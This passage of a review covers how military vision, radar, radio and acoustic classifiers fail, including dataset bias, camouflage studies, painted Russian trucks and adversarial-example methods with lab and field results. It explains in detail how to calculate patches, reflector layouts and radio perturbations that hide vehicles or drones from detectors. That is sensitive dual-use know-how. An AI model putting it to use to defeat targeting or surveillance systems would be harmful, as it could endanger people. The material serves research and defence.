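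The networks relied on the ground partly because the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type, and the same differences appeared in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised the contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, although the larger ones still used its texture.

Specialists had warned about MSTAR's backgrounds since 2004, and some hoped newer data would solve the problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger collection intended to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. In one of its official tests, a network trains on images from sandstone and bare soil, then has to recognise the vehicles at a factory, in a built-up area and in woodland. Shaya ran this test with and without the background. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

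| What the network saw | Accuracy on familiar terrain | Accuracy on new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the distant background raised accuracy on new terrain by 8 points, to 30.8 percent, so that background had misled the network. But accuracy was still poor, so the distant background explains only a small part of the loss. The ground close to the vehicle may explain more. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45, so most of the square was still ground. The task is also harder than many military ones because the network has to distinguish 13 models of car. Software that only had to separate cars from trucks would probably lose less accuracy.

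Prior training on about 180,000 radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network with that training, scored 4 to 6 points higher than Shaya's ordinary network when the vehicle was missing, and only 16.8 percent on the new terrain. An official comparison that used other training settings put SARATR-X slightly ahead of the same type of ordinary network, at 19.5 percent against 16.5, so it is unclear which copes better, though neither copes well.

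Shaya also varied the radar's viewing angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

An army may have images of its enemy's older vehicles from every angle but only a few of the newest one. Shaya simulated this by withholding all images of ten vehicle types at the test angle while training the network on the other 30 types at that angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when the network had no images of any type at that angle. The network labeled 89.5 percent of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of them. It identified the other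 30 types correctly 69 percent of the time, so a user could easily have trusted it. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the published results do not include confidence scores.

Large general-purpose models are trained on far more kinds of images than any military detector, but they still make errors that people would not. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested such models on 2,876 short visual questions that ordinary people find easy, and found consistent weaknesses. The questions covered everyday perception, so the result does not show how well the models would recognise a tank in the snow.

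### Real camouflage in the TNO study

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, published in September 2026 by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues measured how much real camouflage reduces a detector's performance. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. The test photographs covered only seven of the classes, so the researchers compared the results with those for 190 photographs of the same seven classes without camouflage.

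The detector's score is its mean average precision, a standard measure. For each class, the detector's reports are ranked from most to least confident. Suppose the test images contain two T-90 tanks and the detector makes three T-90 reports, of which the first and third are right. When it finds the first tank, 100 percent of its reports so far are correct. When it finds the second, two out of three are, or 67 percent. The average precision for the T-90 is the average of these two percentages, 83 percent. The final score is the mean over all classes.

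A detection counts as correct only if it has the right label and its box fits the vehicle closely enough. The fit is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. If two boxes of equal size share 80 percent of their area, the fit is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67 percent. Stein and colleagues calculated the score at ten required levels of fit, from 50 to 95 percent, and took the average. A detection with a 67 percent fit would pass at four of those levels. A score of 86.6 therefore does not mean that the detector recognised 86.6 percent of the vehicles.

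The detector scored 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. The score fell to 54.1 with foliage (93 images) and 60.4 with netting (141 images), because both break up a vehicle's outline. It fell only to 75.4 with multispectral camouflage, a covering designed to work against several kinds of sensor. This covering changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible. The 75.4 score comes from 69 images of only four classes, and photographs can't show how the covering performs against heat sensors or radar.

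The researchers then tried to restore the detector's performance without training it on real camouflaged images. They used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training photographs, producing 1,080 artificial images. For comparison, they also trained a detector on photographs with black bars drawn across them.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
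|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited by the Qwen model | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 50% edited by an adapted Qwen model | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The best results were gains of 20.1 points for foliage, 14.4 for netting and 4.4 for multispectral camouflage, but no single detector achieved all three. The standard Qwen model generated convincing leaves and nets, but its multispectral camouflage made the detector worse. The 4.4-point gain came after the researchers adapted the model with 14 real examples, and the resulting detector did worse on foliage and netting.

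The best overall score, 69.9, recovers 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage. Black bars alone recovered 5.8 points, so a good part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers compared different proportions of artificial images on the test photographs and reported the best result.

These figures come from photographs that were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle plainly visible, so they don't measure the chance of hiding a tank from a drone. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, such as one self-propelled gun from another. A drone looking for any armoured vehicle doesn't need to make that distinction, but it has to find the vehicle from above and from much further away. The two sets of photographs also didn't show the same vehicles before and after camouflage,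 so other differences between the sets may explain some of the loss.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers parked with tyres laid across their wings. The defence website The War Zone suggested that the Russians wanted to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that steer by image matching, which compares the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. Image matching doesn't require machine learning, but tyres could spoil the match by breaking up the outline of the wing.

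In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of his website's theory. Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some models, since she dealt with them as an official, though she gave no figures. It is weaker evidence of what the Russians intended, and it doesn't show that a missile ever missed a bomber because of the tyres.

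### Striped trucks

Photographs posted online at the end of May 2026 showed Russian Ural and KamAZ trucks with white patterns covering their usual dark green, including on the wheels. Some had zebra stripes and others leaf-like swirls. At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply routes with medium-range drones, including the American-made Hornet, which uses AI to help pick out targets.

Russian military bloggers made the claim that the paint was aimed at machine vision. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes one who said it was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, and another who named the Hornet. Western experts found the explanation convincing because the stripes make a truck easier for people to see.

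Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, argues that the paint could work because striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, adds that vision models often depend on very specific features, which the stripes obscure. In the simulation with dazzle-painted ships, a similar effect appeared only in bright weather.

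The stripes may do nothing against a thermal camera, which records heat from the truck's engine and body. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, says Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both visible-light and thermal cameras. If the drones detect targets mainly by thermal imaging, she expects paint to give very little protection unless it also changes how the truck gives off heat.

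People still take part in the attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* cites a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, who said that a human always authorises a strike. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) goes further, stating that every drone needs at least one operator. This is hard to reconcile with Kryzhanivska's account of Russian designs that need no operator.

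An operator who sees a striped truck on the screen will still recognize it as a truck. But the Hornet's software can mark possible targets for the operator to confirm, and one operator can supervise several drones. A truck that the software fails to mark may go unnoticed because nobody is watching that drone's video closely. The paint is therefore most likely to protect a truck while a drone is searching for targets. Once the operator has picked a truck, the software only has to follow it, and bold stripes might make that easier.

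United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone commander said the stripes would not prevent strikes in any way. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. Neither offered data, and the commander had an obvious reason to sound confident. A fair test would compare how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The trucks would have to be alike apart from the paint, unlike the painted and plain ships of 1918.

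Any advantage may also be short-lived. Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), expects a paint scheme to work only until developers have retrained the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. The TNO results suggest that developers could start retraining sooner by using artificial images, though that study did not include stripes. Newdick notes that a drone could learn to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

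Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Such errors would put civilians at risk. If the Russians painted over the stripes on their trucks, a detector trained on those stripes would keep reacting to stripes until someone retrained it.

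## Adversarial examples against cameras, radar, acoustic sensors and radio receivers

Whoever painted stripes on Russian trucks had to guess what would confuse a drone's software. With an adversarial example, the attacker calculates it.

In this calculation, the input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and *y* is its correct label. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the answer of the model *f* is. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, whereas the attacker looks for a change to the input, δ, that makes it large:

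maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), where no number in δ is larger than ε

Without the limit ε, the attacker could swap a photograph of a tank for one of a tree. In computer experiments, researchers usually set ε so low that people hardly notice the change. An attacker who wants a particular mistake, such as "truck" for a tank, maximises the score of that label instead.

### Why tiny changes add up

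The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear tank detector has 1,000 inputs with weights that average 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative, and reports a tank whenever the total is above zero. An attacker can change each input by 0.01, which is hard to see on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by an average of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, and a tank that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5.

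Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because about half of the changes raise the total and the rest lower it, so they mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.1 in size, random changes of 0.01 typically move the total by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from about 30-fold here to 1,000-fold for a million inputs. A detector can therefore do well on noisy images and still be easy to attack.

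Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read digits altered this much, but the model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. The attack was digital and white-box, meaning that the researchers edited the image files and knew all the model's weights.

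A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because it processes the image in many layers. The attacker can instead calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient as if it were the weights of a linear model:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of *L* with respect to *x*)

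The sign is +1 for pixels where brightening raises the loss and −1 where darkening does, so every pixel changes by the full ε in the harmful direction. On one photograph, a change the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file changed a deep network's answer. Later methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, because the gradient changes with the image.

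Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The linear model shows how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

An attacker needs the target model or a stand-in to calculate the gradient. Attacks designed on a stand-in often work on the target too, because an altered image that fools one network tends to fool others with different designs and training data.

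### Patterns that survive outside the computer

An attacker on the battlefield can only alter a physical object, because he has no way to edit the pixels inside an enemy drone. He also doesn't choose the angle or distance from which the camera sees that object. Early adversarial images often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint or lighting.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem by including the changes in the calculation. Their program repeatedly draws the object in random positions, at random distances and in random lighting. It calculates the gradient for each view, then adjusts the surface colours to improve the average result. In symbols, it looks for the altered object *x′* that maximises

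E[log *P*(*y′* | *t*(*x′*))] − λ E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))]

Here *t* is a random change of view, E is the average over many such changes, and *P* is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen label *y′*. The second term penalises the visible difference *d* between the altered object and the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The best pattern from one direction may not be the best on average across several. Suppose one pattern fools a model 99 percent of the time from the front but only 5 percent from each of four other directions, while a second fools it 60 percent of the time from each of the five. An attacker who considered only the front view would choose the first, although it averages about 24 percent across the five directions and the second averages 60.

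Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times. Both tests were physical and white-box. The researchers also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions.

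An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can use an adversarial patch. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change and confined the change to one part of the image. They optimized the patch's average performance across many background images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in almost any scene. In a physical test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The classifier was one of five they had used to design the patch.

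A patch designed on four models and tested digitally on a fifth also worked, but it had to be larger. In a physical test on a commercial phone app, the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The attack relies on a classifier having to choose one label for the whole image. Brown and colleagues expected a detector, which labels each object separately, to report both a toaster and the banana. To hide a tank from a detector, an attacker would need a pattern calculated for that purpose.

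### Cameras

An attacker can try to fool a camera by changing the colours and texture of a surface. But printers and paints reproduce only some colours, mud covers part of the pattern, and at long range a whole vehicle may fill only a few pixels. A colour that looks right at noon also looks different at dusk.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tackled the lighting problem with a pattern that covers a whole car. The researchers reconstructed the car in 3D from photographs and separated the colour of its surface from the light falling on it, so their program could show the car under different lighting. They also concentrated on the viewpoints and lighting in which the pattern did worst, because a good average can hide conditions in which it fails completely.

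The physical test used about 1,200 photographs of a 1:24 scale model car carrying the pattern, taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a real car. The attack was white-box because the detector, YOLOv3, was also used to calculate the pattern. Its average precision, measured as in the TNO camouflage study but with a single required fit of 50 percent, fell from 0.91 to 0.28. With the pattern, it scored 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. An earlier method's pattern did nearly as well in normal light, at 0.23, but had little effect in low light, where the detector scored 0.82.

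How well the pattern transferred depended heavily on the type of detector. In digital tests with images from a driving simulator, it lowered the scores of five other common detectors from 0.57–0.74 to 0.02–0.25. It was much weaker against two large general-purpose vision models, lowering DINO's score only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. Military detectors built on such models would probably be harder to fool with a pattern designed on an older, smaller model.

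### Synthetic aperture radar

A metal object on the ground contributes to many of the echoes that make up a SAR image. It appears in the image as a spot whose brightness depends on its shape and the direction from which the radar views it. An attacker on the ground therefore cannot brighten one chosen pixel by 3 percent and darken the one next to it.

A digital attack that ignores how a sensor forms an image may produce an image that no real scene could. Keeping the changes small doesn't prevent this, because even a tiny change to the pixels can be physically impossible, and a piece of bent metal can be enough to cause a large one. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier method because it adds reflections in radar shadows, where there is no radar signal to reflect. The paper also notes that an attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) has less need to be subtle,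 because people find the images hard to interpret and rely on software.

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) stretched and squeezed images from MSTAR, an old collection of radar images of military vehicles. They distorted the background more than the area around the vehicle, because networks trained on MSTAR rely heavily on the background. In white-box tests on eight networks, the warping caused errors on 79 percent of the images that the networks had previously classified correctly, compared with 74 percent for the best older method tested. However, the attack alters digital images, and an army can't stretch the ground around a real vehicle. The researchers acknowledge that carrying out the attack physically "remains challenging", but suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes to the radar, might eventually make it possible.

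In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which an army could place on the ground. These are sets of metal plates at right angles, and they work like the reflectors that Russian forces used to create a false bridge. Earlier simulated attacks with reflectors assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look, but *SAIPAS* does not. Each reflector is bright over about a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every direction.

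The researchers calculated how a reflector's echo varies with the viewing angle, passed the simulated echo through the steps that turn real echoes into an image, and added the result to MSTAR images. A search program then looked for the arrangement that maximised a classifier's average loss over many viewing angles, the same averaging that Athalye and colleagues had used for the turtle. All the results below are simulated and white-box, and give the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

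| Reflectors | Knowledge of viewing angle | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| 3, calculated | None | 40.7% |
| 4, calculated | None | 69.1% |
| 8, calculated | None | 82.2% |
| 1, calculated | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, calculated | Exact | Up to 99.2% |

The most informative comparison is between random and calculated placement. Both put one reflector in view from every side, so the difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent comes from calculating the positions rather than from the mere presence of bright spots. The 99.2 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to design it.

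In black-box tests, an arrangement calculated on the main classifier fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9 percent of the time. Arrangements calculated on other networks usually transferred less well. MobileNetV2 was fooled least often, whichever network the researchers used to calculate the arrangement.

MSTAR also made the task easier because, for each vehicle type, all the images used in this study show the same scene from different angles. The researchers therefore designed and tested each reflector arrangement on a vehicle that never moved. Lemeire and colleagues say the attack would be less effective if the vehicle moved relative to its background. Their simulation also leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and cases where a hull or turret blocks a reflector from view. The attacker would need to know the radar's technical specifications and place each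 reflector precisely. According to the paper, nobody has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system.

Even a successful attack of this kind changes only the label. The classifier may misclassify a tank as a bulldozer, but the radar image still shows a vehicle, now with an extra bright spot. An attack on a detector, by contrast, can make the object disappear from the software's output.

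Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tried to fool systems that detect ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Ships usually look bright against the sea on radar, so pasting an ordinary patch over one leaves an obvious mark. Their attenuation patch instead darkens part of the ship by an amount that depends on how bright that part was. They calculated the patch using gradients, averaging over random crops, rotations and brightness levels.

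In a digital white-box test on 100 images, the detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. The share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 percent, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The best older patch lowered the score only to 64.0. That comparison favours the new method because the researchers used each ship's known position to place and size the attenuation patch but placed the older patches at random. The patch also transferred to five detectors they had not used, all from the same YOLO family as the original.

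The researchers describe the patch as physically realisable, but they have not built the transmitter it would need. To cancel part of the ship's echo, a jammer would have to send a signal that closely matched the radar's pulses and arrived out of phase with the echo. If the timing were wrong, the signal would make the ship brighter on radar.

### Radio receivers

Armies use software to sort the radio signals they pick up. One kind identifies a signal's modulation, the way in which a radio wave carries data, which helps to identify the transmitter. Another detects drones by their control and video signals. The attacker can transmit a disturbance that reaches the receiver together with the original signal, but the radio channel changes it on the way. Distance weakens it, and reflections from buildings and hills shift its timing. The receiver picks up

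*r* = *H*₁*x* + *H*₂δ + noise

where *x* is the original signal, δ is the disturbance, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ describe what the channel does to each. The attacker's limit is now the total power of δ. In the linear model with 1,000 inputs, a channel that halved every change would reduce the shift from 1.0 to 0.5. A delay of half a wave would turn every rise into a fall, and the attack would strengthen the correct answer.

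Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated this problem with a classifier for eleven types of modulation. Disturbances designed without regard to the channel failed, while those designed for a known channel fooled only the receiver at the end of that channel. To fool several receivers with one transmission, the researchers had to account for all of their channels. Most of the attacks were white-box, but the researchers also designed a black-box version for an attacker with limited information.

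Transmission over the air was a serious obstacle to early attacks on radio signal classifiers. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, demonstrated digital white-box and black-box attacks on a public dataset of signals, but a year later *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) still described it as unclear whether such attacks would survive transmission. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, then made them work between physical, software-controlled radios, aiming to protect a radio link from jammers and eavesdroppers that use classifiers to recognise it. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) also aims to protect communications, but leaves signal fading and eavesdroppers with unknown classifiers to future work.

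The strongest physical result concerns drone detectors, many of which convert radio signals into a picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other, and search it with the same software that finds objects in photographs. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) optimised the radio wave itself rather than the pixels of this picture, because a transmitter might not be able to reproduce altered pixels. They shifted the wave randomly in time during the calculation so that it would work without being synchronised with the drone. They optimised it both to lower the detector's confidence for one type of drone and to keep its output for other drones the same.

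In digital white-box tests on five detectors, average precision for the chosen drone fell from at least 0.90 to at most 0.08. When the researchers computed the attack without using the target detector's design (a black-box attack), average precision fell to between 0.33 and 0.64. Random noise had almost no effect.

In the physical tests, the researchers transmitted the disturbance in an office, with the drones 3 to 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The detectors missed between 71.5 and 100 percent of the chosen drone's signals, compared with 0.2 to 9.6 percent without the attack. They never missed more than 18.3 percent of the other drones' signals, so the system would still have appeared to work to an operator. The attack was grey-box, meaning the researchers knew the detectors' designs but had calculated the disturbance on copies trained with other data.

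The physical tests took place in an office, where conditions are much easier for the attacker than at a front line. The drones were switched on but not flying, so the channel barely changed, and the chosen drone stayed on one frequency. These tests covered only one drone model. In digital tests, Gazit and colleagues got uneven results with three other models, and for one of them two of the five detectors still scored 0.90 or more. The drone's side also has to transmit extra energy, which might reveal it to a receiver that simply measures signal strength and direction.

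### Acoustic sensors and sonar

Acoustic attacks face the same problem as radio attacks. The attacker can play a sound near a microphone but can't choose what the microphone records, because the sound fades, echoes and reaches each microphone at a different time.

In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) studied a drone that locates itself in a room from the echoes of its own rotors. Such a system could replace satellite navigation or cameras indoors or in the dark. Their attacker has one loudspeaker. Because the drone moves, a sound calculated for one position might fail at the next, so they looked for a single repeating sound that would cause the largest average error over many positions. They limited its loudness, and they allowed only frequencies that fit the rhythm of the rotors because the drone could easily filter out any others.

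The attack was white-box, and the researchers simulated how sound travels using a model fitted to measurements from real rooms. They report that the attack significantly reduced the accuracy of the drone's position estimates. Putting the loudspeaker in the best place was only slightly more effective than putting it in the middle of the room, so an attacker who can't control its position may lose little, at least indoors. Conditions outdoors, with wind and few echoes, would be very different for both the navigation method and the attack.

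Underwater, an attacker could change how an object reflects sound or add sound. Warships already tow decoys that imitate a ship's noise to draw torpedoes away, and an adversarial version would emit noise calculated to fool a particular classifier. The review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes an attack that uses a model of how rough surfaces scatter sound. It targets images from side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed on either side of a vessel. The review also covers a study of adversarial noise in sonar spectrograms, which show sound by time and frequency. Both concern the data that reaches the classifier. At sea, temperature layers bend sound and the surface and seabed reflect it, so it would be hard to predict how calculated noise would change before it reached the enemy's sonar.

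## Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks and how to stop them. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues concluded in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many of the attackers assumed in this literature were unrealistic or contrived. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier.

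The sceptical argument, applied to war, has four premises. An army seldom knows which model it has to fool. It can't choose the angle or distance from which a drone sees its tanks. The enemy may be using radar and radio receivers as well as cameras. And the army has cheaper options, such as nets and decoys.

RAND tested this argument early and carefully. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted communications. Software analyses each feed, another program combines the results, and people check only what the software reports. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset, which would be a false negative. The researchers assumed that the enemy would have to alter physical objects or signals,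 because one who had already broken into American computers could do more harm than altering images.

### Knowledge of the model

Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy protects a model. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as ships and trucks. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew. An attacker without a copy of the network had to train a stand-in.

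| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The whole model (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Secrecy made little difference. Even when the researchers also blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20 percent. This weakens the first premise, although the study's key findings list high knowledge requirements as an obstacle. However, the setting was easy for the attacker, who could change every pixel of an image file. The researchers also suggested that the stand-in may have closely resembled the original because the photographs were so uniform.

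One defence is for an army to split its training data, build several models and replace any that the enemy steals. But models trained on a third of the data each scored only 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, worse than the single model. A second defence, shuffling the pixels before recognition, made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's own accuracy by 20 percent.

### Height and angle

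To test the second premise, the RAND team attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They drove the Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested three detectors and had full knowledge of how each one worked. When they pasted the patches into image files, detection fell almost to zero.

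The patches had much less effect on film than in the digital tests. At about 100 feet they could still confuse the detectors, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects. Above that height the camera no longer showed the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared. The study gives no success rate for the filmed test, and one of the detectors often misidentified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a patch would hide a vehicle from a detector trained to find it.

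Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. That probably overstates the size needed, which depends on how much ground each pixel covers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used images in which each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a 2-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. If the drone flew twice as high with the same camera, the decal would shrink to 18 pixels, but a longer lens would restore it to 36. A distant camera with enough resolution to distinguish a tank from a truck should also capture the coarser parts of a pattern.

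With a fixed lens, an attack can become much less effective as the camera gets higher. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues put a printable decal on vehicle roofs and tested it on a model that labels every pixel of an image. The decal worked 69 percent of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent from 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. It worked best from directly above and never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

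Another of their tests strongly supports the second premise. They calculated a separate pattern for each of 24 images, within the same limits on colour and detail, and all 24 patterns worked. The single decal meant for every vehicle and viewpoint worked on only 10 of those images. The method could defeat the model whenever the attacker knew exactly what the camera would see, but an attacker in the field does not know this.

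### Radar and combined sensors

A pattern printed for a camera has no effect on radar, so the enemy in RAND's scenario also needs a way to fool synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Zhang and colleagues simulated a corner reflector about a foot wide at the centre of each vehicle. This lowered the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56.

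The researchers judged reflectors a poor way to hide, because a bright spot on the radar image attracts attention and may prompt the operator to send a camera. Their retraining result covered only one arrangement, a single reflector at the centre, and the defender has to know about the trick before retraining can begin. A transmitter that sends false echoes could hide objects from both software and people, so they saw no reason for an enemy who had one to use it only to fool AI.

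RAND examined an accident involving combined sensors rather than testing an attack on them. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software reclassified the woman at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

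According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Nobody was attacking the car, so the accident is weak evidence of how hard it is to fool several sensors deliberately. But it shows that adding sensors protects a system only if the software combines their data well. RAND recommended software that keeps following an object when its label changes.

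### Cheaper ways to hide

The fourth premise had the most support in RAND's test of intercepted speech. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways, then ran the recordings through software that identifies voices.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
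| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A lower sampling rate means that the recording stores fewer measurements of the sound per second. Cutting the rate by 10 percent, which listeners didn't notice, did far more damage than the calculated noise. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had calculated the noise to defeat a different kind of software, which turns speech into text, and it worked every time against that software. They altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", without any audible change.

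When the researchers sent recordings over a radio, the calculated noise was lost, and static made both the altered and the original versions useless for transcription. They noted that a newer method called FAKEBOB had worked 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, but such tests are usually done in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Even so, they considered audio attacks the closest of all adversarial attacks to military use.

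For vehicles, a camouflage net is a simpler alternative that requires no calculation, and it clearly lowered a detector's score in the TNO study. A net also hides a vehicle from people, whereas a bright patch may draw their attention.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, tries to remove that disadvantage by calculating patterns in standard camouflage colours. In computer images of people wearing the patterns, a detector's average precision fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for uncalculated patterns in the same colours. Switching to another set of colours largely cancelled the effect, so fading or mud might also cancel it. The study did not test printed cloth and explicitly does not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in reality.

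### Physical trials in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report that calculated patterns work on real objects, though often small ones. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, covered a whole car with a pattern. In simulation, the average precision of the detector they designed it against fell from 90 to 2, and that of five other detectors fell to between 6 and 28. For the physical test, they printed the pattern on 1:24 scale models and found the conditions harder than in simulation. The pattern was weakest in views from near ground level, where uncovered parts such as the tyres revealed the car.

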